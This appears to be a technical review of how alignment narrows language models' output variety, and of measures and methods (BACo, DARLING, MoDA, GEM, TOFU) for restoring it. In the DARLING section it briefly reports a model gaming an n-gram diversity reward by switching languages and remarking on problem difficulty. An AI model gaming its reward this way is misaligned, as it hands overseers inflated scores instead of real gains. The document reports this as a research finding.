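Two claims need different evidence. The first is that some of the variety lost in alignment did not have to be lost to improve quality. The second is that a single system can be as good as an aligned model and much more varied.

To show that alignment reduced variety needlessly, researchers would have to find answers that the aligned model no longer gives but that are as good as the ones it still gives, because dropping those can't have raised its quality. They could compare equal numbers of acceptable answers from the base and aligned models. If the base model's answers contained more ideas even under a strict standard of acceptability, the aligned model would have lost good answers. If the two sets were equally varied under every standard, alignment would have removed only bad answers.

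One system whose answers are both varied and good would be enough to show that variety and quality can be separated. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because another method might work. The best evidence against the claim would be a finding that more varied sets of human answers are always worse, which would mean that people can't achieve both either.

Neither claim implies the other. A base model's good alternatives might be mixed in with so much bad text that finding them would take a lot of work. A new system might get its variety from somewhere else, such as retrieved documents, without recovering anything that alignment removed.

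### Why one point per model isn't enough

Most comparisons report one diversity score and one quality score for each model. When Wang and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B, the base model scored higher on diversity and the aligned model on quality. One pair of scores per model can't show which model offers the better trade-off, because each model's scores change with temperature.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated text from real text. Many papers had reported that GANs produced better text than ordinary language models, but had not measured diversity. On one synthetic test, where a lower score means better text, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and an ordinary model scored 9.40 at temperature 1. Only lowering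 the temperature to 0.4, which reduces variety, improved the ordinary model's score to 5.50, better than all four GANs.

Caccia and colleagues therefore proposed a temperature sweep, sampling each model at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is the better choice whatever balance the user wants, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on that balance. In their sweeps, the ordinary models beat the GANs across the whole range.

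The best diversity a system reaches at each level of quality is its diversity-quality frontier. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, describe the choice of a point on it as maximising

G = Q + λH

where Q is the average human rating, H is the entropy of the output, and λ is the value of diversity for the task. At a λ of 0, only quality matters. They compared ways of sampling from GPT-2, at five settings each, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. At high entropy the standard methods did about equally well. At low entropy top-p did best and temperature worst. A test at one level of diversity could have found either a tie or a clear winner, so they conclude that a fair comparison needs equal diversity over a whole range.

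Adjusting temperature may not be enough to compare a base model with an aligned one, because their curves may never reach the same quality. In the GPT-2 study, ratings rose with a sentence's probability only up to a point, after which the sentences became repetitive. A low temperature also doesn't make a base model answer the request. If the most likely continuation is a worksheet, the model writes the worksheet more reliably. Researchers could instead raise the aligned model's temperature until its quality falls to the base model's level, but then they would be comparing broken text.

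Researchers can separate variety from quality by measuring diversity only among answers that pass a quality threshold, then repeating the comparison with stricter thresholds. A threshold can also distinguish ten mediocre answers from five excellent and five useless ones, even though both sets could have an average quality of 5 out of 10.

Some studies reduce each curve to the area under it, as *Control the Temperature* (2025) does with diversity counted only among correct answers. The area can hide the most important difference between two models, which is whether each does well at high diversity or at high quality. In the sweeps by Wang and colleagues, the base and aligned models covered almost the same area on meaning-based measures (0.098 and 0.104), which could be true even if one did well only at high diversity and the other only at high quality. On word-based measures, the aligned model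 supplied 49% of the best points reached by any method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures, which made the model write long, poor text that inflated its diversity scores.

### Precision and recall

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, measure both properties by comparing a model's texts with human ones. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the range of human texts. Recall is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's texts. A model that writes one good kind of text over and over has high precision and low recall. The calculation has four steps:

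1. Collect 4,000 human texts and 4,000 texts from the model, and compute a simplified embedding for each.
2. Around each human text, draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Together, the balls mark the range of human texts.
3. Mark the range of the model's texts in the same way.
4. Count the model's texts inside the human range for precision, and the human texts inside the model's range for recall.

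Measuring precision and recall separately can distinguish failures that get similar results on a single score. In a test where the reference set was news articles on world affairs and sport, MAUVE scores were nearly the same for a set with no sport and a set with business and science added. Separate scores would differ, because the set with no sport has low recall and the set with extra topics has low precision.

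When models continued passages of web text, the chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than the base versions. When models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, adding more examples to the prompt greatly increased the chat models' recall, but it stayed below the base models'.

These results fit the usual picture of alignment, but the measure has features that favour base models. It uses web text, which is close to what they trained on. Recall is also sensitive to outliers, because a generated text far from all the others gets a large ball, which can include human texts that the model never came close to matching. A base model's digressions could therefore raise its recall.

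Precision measures resemblance to the reference texts, so an excellent story unlike any of them counts as a failure. The scores also stabilize only at about 3,000 samples, so researchers would need thousands of human answers to the same prompt to measure within-prompt diversity.

### How many answers will the user look at?

Suppose a base model gives an acceptable answer 25% of the time, spread evenly over 20 ideas, and an aligned model always gives an acceptable answer, spread evenly over three. If a is the share of acceptable answers and M the number of ideas, the expected number of different acceptable ideas in n samples is

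M × [1 − (1 − a/M)ⁿ]

| Samples | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 11.1 | 3.0 |

Comparing equal numbers of samples shows which model to use. The aligned model is more useful for up to 12 samples, and the base model is more useful from 13. Comparing equal numbers of *acceptable* answers shows whether good alternatives disappeared. Eight acceptable answers from the base model would contain 6.7 distinct ideas on average, compared with 2.9 for the aligned model, so the aligned model has lost good ideas regardless of how many samples are drawn.

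The effort of filtering also matters. On average, 48 of the base model's 64 answers are unacceptable. A program might reject them with very little computation, but a person would have to read all 64 to find 11 ideas. If a checker wrongly accepted 10% of the unacceptable answers, those would make up nearly a quarter of what remained. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that people often sample five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model. At that number, the aligned model in the example is the better choice.

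For 22 tasks in which a program can check validity, Sorensen and colleagues draw 100 answers from each model and count the different valid ones, which they call the yield. In the example, the yields would be about 14 and 3. They treat answers as different unless the text matches exactly, which works for short answers but would count every rewording of a story as a new one.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, include the user's patience in the score. Their 1,100 prompts are requests that should get varied answers, such as asking for a riddle or the best car to buy. A classifier puts two answers in the same class if someone who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. The benchmark reports the number of classes among ten answers, and also their utility. The utility formula assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p:

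U = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i, scored from 1 to 10 based on a reward model. The term newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With p = 0.8 and ten answers, the first answer has a weight of 0.22 and the tenth has a weight of 0.03. Ten copies of an answer of quality 8 score 1.8, while ten different answers of that quality score 8. Ten different answers of quality 1 score only 1, even though they form ten classes, the maximum possible.

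The 20 models tested, all of them aligned, ranked differently by utility than by number of classes. Llama 3.2 1B had the most classes, 6.74, but came 15th on utility, while Gemma 2 2B came first on utility with 5.66 classes. The larger Gemma and Llama models did better when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as patience, p, rose. If acceptable answers in the earlier example are worth 10 and the others 0, and there is no limit on the number of answers, the base model overtakes the aligned one only when p exceeds about 0.91, which means the user looks at about 12 answers on average.

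The classifier limits how precisely the benchmark can count distinct answers. Khoriaty and colleagues object that agreement with the classifier's labels might show only that two models agree with each other. If the classifier wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs at random, ten equivalent answers would form about two classes on average instead of one. Such errors inflate the lowest counts most, so they make narrow models look more varied than they are.

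### Which differences count?

Reif and colleagues interviewed researchers, one of whom had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher wondered whether such stories count as similar. Text has no agreed unit of variation, so any count of ideas depends on a rule for what makes two answers different.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, propose a separate rule for each of eight kinds of task:

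| Task | Difference that counts |
|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | None |
| Question with many correct answers | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | A different option |
| Mathematics problem | A different method |
| Practical or design problem | A different strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A different plot, genre, tone or similar element |
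| Advice or opinion | A different view |

Eleven annotators judged whether the answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, without seeing these rules. The majority verdict had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with LLM judges that had the rules, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for differences in vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The test was small, with 15 pairs for each kind of task, and it left out mathematics because the annotators lacked the background.

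Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly. They sampled GPT-4o in several ways, including by asking it for variety. The more varied answers looked much worse when the researchers measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model. When LLM judges instead counted differences by the rules above and graded quality with a checklist for each prompt, the loss of quality nearly disappeared.

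This result gives some support to the claim that one system can have both variety and quality, but the researchers changed the diversity and quality measures at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The checklist grades also ran only from 1 to 5, and the answers scored between 4 and 5, so the scale may be too coarse to show a modest decline in quality. All the models were aligned, so the result provides no direct evidence about what alignment removed.

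### Judges that prefer typical text

If a judge prefers typical text, it will underrate good but unusual answers, and quality will seem to require less variety. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence from Wataoka and colleagues that LLM judges favour text to which they assign higher probability, which might lead them to prefer familiar answers to better ones. One of the two quality scores used by Wang and colleagues has this preference built in, because it measures how probable an answer is under the aligned model. It therefore gives a base model's answer a lower score when the aligned model would be unlikely to write it.

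Judges have other biases that could distort a comparison between base and aligned models. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier studies found that LLM judges and reward models both favour longer answers, and that LLM judges also favour their own outputs.

Automatic scores are also less reliable when answers are similar in quality, and comparing diversity at equal quality depends on judging such answers. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models and LLM judges correlated much less with human ratings among these answers, and that they also matched human ratings less well where annotators disagreed.

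Wang and colleagues' results show that a reward model's scores can fail to reflect a large advantage that human raters see in a more varied system. On NoveltyBench prompts, the reward model gave an aligned model's answers 5.93 and the more varied system's 5.85, while human raters gave them 2.83 and 4.04 out of 5.

### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would compare all the checkpoints of a model family such as Olmo 3, along with any system that might have both variety and quality. It would need these controls:

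- Prompts that suit each model. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, gave every model plain-text prompts, and the aligned version of Qwen 2.5 translated and summarised worse than its base version, probably for that reason. Researchers could try several formats on practice prompts and keep the best one for each model.
- Matched length. Asking for a set length and comparing only answers close to it would avoid cutting longer answers short.
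- A range of quality thresholds. The 20 ideas in the earlier example might all be barely acceptable. If only three of them passed a stricter threshold, the base model's advantage would disappear.
- Enough samples, with results for every budget from one answer to several hundred. Small samples can hide failures to match a target distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) found that models which seemed to match one over 100 samples did worse when tests used 500 or 1,000.
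- Judges that played no part in training. A model trained to please a particular reward model will look better than it is when the same reward model grades it.
- Human raters who don't know which model wrote each answer. Each answer needs several, since agreement between raters in the GPT-2 study was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters should also compare whole sets. Reif and colleagues found that people judged which of two sets was more diverse more accurately from a graph that merged the shared wording than from a list, while lists worked better for finding specific differences.
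- A human reference set, with many people answering each prompt once and raters scoring their answers alongside the models'. This would show how much variety good answers to a prompt can have. For 100 of its prompts, NoveltyBench has answers from eight of its own researchers, who were more varied than most of the models even though they all came from one institution. But eight people are too few to show the full range. If 20 ideas were equally common, eight people would name fewer than seven of them on average, and 50 people would name about 18.

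## Which methods have achieved both variety and quality?

Several methods have made an aligned model's answers more varied without lowering their quality scores, but none of the studies had all the controls needed for a decisive test. The most informative studies compare the method with a temperature sweep to see whether it gives more variety than changing the temperature does at the same quality.

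### Sampling only where it is safe

Temperature controls randomness crudely because it applies the same setting to every token. Many words can follow "Once upon a time there was a", but usually only one number can follow an equals sign. In an example from *Control the Temperature*, a model calculates how much a girl spent on football gear. When it writes the price of her cleats, the most likely token, 20, leads to the correct total of $115, while sampling 30 instead leads to $105.

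The proposed remedy, selective sampling, measures the danger of drawing a random token after a partial answer x:

risk(x) = R(x) − average of R(x followed by v), over tokens v drawn from the model

R is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by choosing its most likely token at every later step, and 0 otherwise. To collect training examples, the researchers took solutions that the model got right this way, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, and let the model finish. They trained a small classifier on these examples to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations. During generation, the method takes the most likely token at those positions and samples at the rest.

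They tested the method on the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 25 answers to each mathematics problem at a range of temperatures. The score was the area under the curve of accuracy against diversity, with diversity counted only among correct answers:

| Problems | Best existing sampling method | Selective sampling |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Reworded versions of the same problems | 0.40 | 0.47 |
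| Pre-algebra | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The six existing methods, including top-p, mostly gave the same trade-off between variety and quality, so switching between them only exchanges one for the other. Selective sampling did better than all six, mainly at high temperatures, where ordinary sampling starts to produce nonsense. At temperatures of 0.5 or below, it had almost no advantage.

The diversity score counted distinct n-grams, so the extra variety may be in how solutions are worded rather than in their methods. The classifier also works only for the model it was trained on, and training it requires problems with checkable answers. Stories have no such answers, so extending the method to creative writing would require another definition of risk.

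### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke, then picks one at random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it in the paper that introduced typicality bias. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, they report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. It also works on commercial chatbots that ignore temperature settings.

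A similar prompt, which asked for several different stories in one reply, helped less in a comparison that included base models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An LLM judge labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of these labels. The prompt increased the aligned models' variety, but they still fell clearly short of their base versions.

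The gap in variety between base and aligned models also tended to grow with model size. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger aligned models generally wrote less varied ones. For Llama, asking for several stories at once stopped the decline but didn't reverse it. This suggests that prompting recovers only part of the lost variety, though it isn't a direct test of verbalized sampling because the prompt didn't ask for probabilities.

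### Two models writing one answer

When Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama-3-8B, the base model was 3.15 times as diverse and the aligned model's average reward was 5.95 times as high, although the second ratio means little because a reward score has no natural zero. Their method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), lets the two models take turns within a single answer. The best version follows these steps for each token:

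1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. If the aligned model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes the token.
3. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, the base model writes it.
4. In all other cases, the aligned model writes it.

Generation can switch from one model to the other only between words. If a user asks for a summer destination, the base model is likely to spread its probability over many places when the answer reaches the place name, so it picks the place. The aligned model handles the sentence structure and the more predictable words. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text, so γ serves as a replacement for temperature.

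Wang and colleagues compared BACo with temperature sweeps of both models and with several other methods that need no retraining. One of these, Nudging, has the base model write most of the text and the aligned model insert occasional tokens. The table shows the area under each method's curve and its share of the best points that any method reached:

| Method | Area, meaning-based measures | Best points, meaning-based | Best points, word-based |
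|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature sweep | 0.098 | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Aligned model, temperature sweep | 0.104 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Nudging | 0.247 | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| BACo | 0.360 | 40.5% | 24.9% |

On meaning-based measures, BACo easily beats both temperature sweeps. On word-based measures, the aligned model's sweep supplies more of the best points, even if high temperatures inflated its scores. Across all measures, that sweep supplies 39.0% of the best points and BACo 32.7%. BACo therefore reaches some combinations of variety and quality that changing the temperature alone does not, but it doesn't reach all of the best ones.

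Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest comparable methods. That figure is hard to reconcile with the areas, since BACo's average area across all the measures, 0.403, is 54% larger than Nudging's 0.261. The separate scores are a better guide to what the method does.

Most of the area comes from mixing the models at all. When the researchers chose at random which model produced each word, the area on NoveltyBench for meaning-based measures was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the best rule. The rule matters more at the frontier, where it supplied 31% of the best points and random choice supplied 17%. When the researchers replaced the base model with a second aligned model, the area fell to 0.006. The variety apparently comes from the base model, which is good evidence that base models contain usable alternatives that aligned models rarely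 produce.

BACo also has the most useful human evaluation. Raters saw a large quality advantage on NoveltyBench, and they scored BACo's answers to ordinary users' requests 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the aligned model. They judged BACo's sets of answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on users' requests. However, only four raters took part, and their agreement about diversity was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also compared BACo with the ordinary aligned model, so their ratings don't show whether that model would have done as well at a well-chosen temperature.

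In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wang and colleagues matched quality by setting γ so that BACo's average reward equalled that of min-p, a sampling method that drops tokens much less likely than the top one. With BACo, 15% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity below 0.6, against 8% with min-p and 5% with top-p. BACo's answers were the most varied, but most still resembled each other closely.

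High values of γ cause a different failure, in which one model ends the answer too soon. Software can detect such answers by their length and regenerate them. BARE, which has an aligned model rewrite a base model's finished drafts, avoids this problem but generates every text twice.

### Stacking layers from two models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Sumita and colleagues combine the first i layers of the aligned model with the remaining layers of its base version, without averaging weights or training further. The combined model takes no more compute to run than either original, and changing i shifts the balance between variety and quality.

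They compared all possible splits with temperatures from 0 to 2 for both original models. These are the areas each method covered beyond a common reference point, multiplied by 1,000, with diversity measured by embeddings:

| Model and task | Merged | Base, temperature sweep | Aligned, temperature sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, summaries | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
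| Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The merged models beat both sweeps for Llama 2 but only tied with the base model's sweep for Qwen. The zeros reflect how badly the aligned Qwen model did with plain-text prompts, so the Qwen results are weak evidence of how merging compares with an aligned model in normal use.

A bigger limitation is that Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summaries, where users rarely want many different versions. They measured only variety for stories and dialogue, where users do want different versions. Merging beat a temperature sweep in most settings, but these results don't show whether a merged model's stories are any good.

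### Rewarding answers for being different

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes DPO's training pairs to favour good answers that are also unusual. The model writes several answers to a prompt. The preferred answer is the rarest of those above a quality threshold, and the rejected one is a common, low-quality answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build the same aim into reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to each prompt and gives answer i the reward

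rewardᵢ = qualityᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the share of the other seven answers that differ from answer i in meaning, according to a trained classifier. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers that of the rest.

Suppose a model writes eight metaphors for time, all with a quality of 8. Five compare time to a river, two to a thief and one to a kettle. Their values of d are 3/7, 6/7 and 1, and multiplying these by quality gives rewards of 3.4, 6.9 and 8.0. The average reward across the eight answers is 4.9, so training makes the river metaphor less likely and the other two more likely. But if the kettle metaphor has a quality of 2, its reward is 2.0 and the average is 4.1, so training makes it less likely even though no other answer resembles it.

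A short calculation shows how much this changes the target of training. If an idea makes up a share p of the model's answers, each other answer differs from it with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

quality × (1 − p)

If we ignore the KL penalty, the shares stop changing when every idea still in use has the same expected reward. For two ideas with qualities of 8 and 7, that happens at 53% and 47%. Under the usual objective with a β of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the ratio of their shares by about 22,000. One weakness is that a model with only two ideas, of qualities 8 and 2, settles at 80% and 20%, so a fifth of its answers are poor. The poor idea disappears if the model has three ideas of quality 8.

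Li and colleagues trained two aligned Llama models on 10,000 requests from real users. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The last column counts distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 2.08 |
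| With DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DivPO's answers were better than the starting model's but less varied. DARLING improved both quality and variety at both model sizes. At sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, its curve of quality against variety lay above those of the starting model and ordinary reinforcement learning, so neither matched DARLING's combination at any temperature in that range. Among methods that change training, this is the clearest evidence that variety and quality can rise together. But both starting models were already aligned, so the experiment doesn't show how DARLING's variety compares with a base model's.

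DARLING also worked on competition mathematics, this time starting from base models. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, first-attempt accuracy over four sets of problems was 14.3% for the base model, 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.9% after DARLING. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 50.2%, 53.4% and 61.0% respectively, so both trained models beat the base model even over many attempts, where base models usually have the advantage. A wrong answer has a quality of 0 in this setting, so it gets no reward however unusual it is.

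The definition of difference strongly affected the results. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of n-grams that appear in no other answer, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate stayed about the same, but its number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, the model learned to inflate its n-gram score by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was, and its first-attempt accuracy fell below that of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

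Removing one step from the standard algorithm mattered almost as much. That step divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which inflates small, noisy differences between answers of similar quality. DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers when this step was kept. Removing it from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no reward for difference, raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28.

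### A separate role for each answer

DARLING makes a model more varied whatever the user wants. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method, MoDA, that can be switched on and off. During training, the model answers each request six times, with a different line such as "You are role 3" in the instructions, and each answer receives the reward

reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance + penalties

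The distance is measured between the embeddings of an answer and the nearest of the other five, so two near-copies earn little even if the remaining answers are far away. The gate is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set each prompt's threshold using the scores of five answers from the model before training. The penalties cover excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. A user who wants one answer leaves the role out, and the model then behaves much like an ordinary aligned model.

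The name of the paper comes from a test in which Qwen3-8B had to name a shade of blue 100 times. It named about 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. The broader results, without written-out reasoning, show where the method improved both properties and where it didn't. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers, and each task has its own quality scale:

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
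|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Proposing hypotheses from data | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Proposing a future research paper | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The model improved in both variety and quality only on the first task. On hypotheses, it became far more varied with a small loss of quality, which many scientists might accept. On research papers, it lost quality and gained almost no variety.

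In other models and settings, quality fell more as variety increased. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, its distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. With GLM-4-9B, distance rose from 0.41 to 0.52 and quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. On another set of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B with reasoning reached an average distance of 0.91. Answers to the same request should at least share a topic, so a distance that close to 1 probably means some were off topic.

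*Forty Shades of Blue* describes MoDA as better than every rival on both variety and quality for those open-ended requests, but it measures quality as accuracy on seven standard tests with the roles switched off. These tests show that training didn't damage the model's general ability, but they don't measure whether the varied answers were good. The main comparison also gives one point for each method instead of a curve across temperatures.

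The same experiments include an outside test of DARLING, with mixed results. When applied to Qwen3-8B with its original kind of data, DARLING raised the distance on NoveltyBench from 0.22 to 0.34, but quality fell from 4.58 to 4.00. With MoDA's data, it improved both distance and quality on NoveltyBench, but average accuracy on the standard tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. DARLING's gains in both variety and quality therefore seem to depend on the model and the data, although researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

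### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer and colleagues argue that SFT teaches two things at once, how to write a good answer and what to write about. Developers want the first, but the second makes every story resemble the stories in the SFT data. To separate them, let z stand for the subject matter of an answer:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

R is the probability of choosing a subject, and Q the probability of a text once the subject is chosen. Their method, annotation-anchored training, aims to keep R from pretraining and take Q from SFT:

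1. Before pretraining, another language model tags each passage with its topic, setting, people and so on. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
2. In SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags and an answer. The loss skips the tags, so the model isn't trained to choose the subjects that are common in the SFT data.
3. In use, the model writes its own tags after the prompt and then an answer to fit them. The software shows only the answer.

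They trained models of three sizes from scratch. The table gives the entropy of the story labels, where higher means more varied:

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The sixfold reduction in collapse that Springer and colleagues report for anchoring applies to their largest model. The reduction for the middle-sized model was a little over twofold. Across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, the anchored models' stories were more varied than the ordinary models' at similar judged quality, so anchoring worked better than changing the ordinary models' temperature. Average accuracy on nine standard tests differed between anchored and ordinary models by no more than 1.4 percentage points at any size.

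The models are so small that "similar quality" is not a high standard. One published anchored story opens with a soaring crime rate and an alarming decline in the medical field, after which "the cities grew strange". A reader might well prefer the ordinary model's story about a young girl named Alice, even though it is more predictable.

One of their experiments addresses why variety disappears. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. With ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the data. Karouzos and colleagues had suspected this from Olmo 3, but this experiment kept the size and source of the data the same. The anchored models' output depended much less on the number of topics in the training data.

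A developer can't add anchoring to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used tags only in SFT, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. They also stopped after SFT, so they didn't test whether the variety would survive preference tuning.

### Gentler losses for supervised fine-tuning

A cheaper option is to keep the usual data and stages but change the SFT loss. Li and colleagues, a different team from DARLING's, designed a loss called GEM that does less damage to the alternatives to each training token. In their four-token example, where the training text contains the third token, the simplest form of GEM lowers only the score of the first, the model's current favourite, instead of all three others. It stops once the third token has become the most likely. The practical version is smoother:

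loss = −log p(target) + Σ p_β(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and p_β is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, proportional to p^(1/β) with β between 0 and 1. Each update treats this copy as fixed. The second term lowers the probability of tokens that are already likely, which partly offsets the push towards the target. With Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues report that GEM beat the ordinary loss by 5 points on chat and 8 points on programming when the model could make repeated attempts, and that it often matched the ordinary loss with half as many attempts.

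Klypa and Cherednichenko add a second correction. Their loss, TOFU, multiplies GEM's updates by a weight that is larger for tokens the model still considers unlikely, so that rare patterns in the SFT data count for more. These are their results for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter base model on short writing tasks, where a lower Self-BLEU means more variety:

| Training | Self-BLEU | Judged quality (out of 5) |
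|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU avoided nearly three quarters of the loss of variety and kept half of the gain in quality. Quality varied so much between prompts, however, that a difference of 0.2 is uncertain. Self-BLEU only measures variety in wording, but TOFU also had the most distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

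It is unclear whether either loss does more than raising the sampling temperature would. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that training with GEM is equivalent to applying the ordinary loss to the sharpened distribution p_β. If training ran to the end, p_β would match the data distribution, and the model would be a flattened version of that distribution, the same as an ordinary SFT model sampled at a temperature of 1/β (about 1.4 for a β of 0.7). They argue that real training stops well before this point and so produces a different model. They may be right, but their tables give only one result per loss. The natural comparison would be with ordinary SFT sampled at a range of higher temperatures.

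The mathematics results look partly like the effect of a higher sampling temperature. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TOFU instead of the ordinary loss raised the share of school problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered average accuracy from 60.1% to 46.8%. On Minerva, a harder set, the share solved at least once rose from 30.9% to 38.6%, while average accuracy fell only from 15.1% to 14.7%.

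### Judges, model sizes and cost

Some of these methods were trained on nearly the same measure later used to evaluate them. DARLING's classifier was trained on human labels collected for NoveltyBench, and DARLING's diversity was then scored on NoveltyBench. MoDA's reward and its main result both use distances between sentence embeddings. In the annotation experiments, the same Qwen model wrote the training tags, labelled the stories for variety and judged their quality. A model can learn to score well on such a measure without its outputs becoming more varied to a human reader, as the n-gram version of DARLING did when it switched languages.

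DARLING's mathematics results are more trustworthy because a program checked the answers. BACo and merging don't train on a score, so they can't exploit one through training. But their developers can still pick the best of several versions after seeing the results, which makes that version look somewhat better than it is.

Except for BACo, the main results here also rest on automatic judges of quality, which can overrate a method as well as underrate it.

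Most of the models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Only DARLING, GEM and one of BACo's tests went up to 70 billion. Alignment seems to narrow larger models more, so a method that restores most of a small model's variety might restore less of a large one's. Outsiders can't try BACo or merging on the leading commercial models, since both need the weights of the base version.

BACo has to keep two models in memory for every user. DARLING and MoDA add a classifier or an embedding model to training but require no extra resources per answer afterwards. Annotation-anchored training is by far the most demanding, because it requires tagging the pretraining data and pretraining the model again.

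### Safety and factual accuracy

Methods that restore a base model's variety may also make the model less safe. Sumita and colleagues warn that merged models may not keep the safety behaviour learned in alignment, because their upper layers come from the base model. Wang and colleagues advise using BACo with content filters and keeping it out of high-stakes settings.

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested safety by giving their fine-tuned models harmful instructions. Qwen3 and Phi-4, which had earlier safety training, complied no more often after TOFU than after ordinary SFT. The models without safety training already complied so often that the test could hardly have detected further harm. On two multiple-choice knowledge tests, models trained with TOFU scored about the same as those trained with ordinary SFT.

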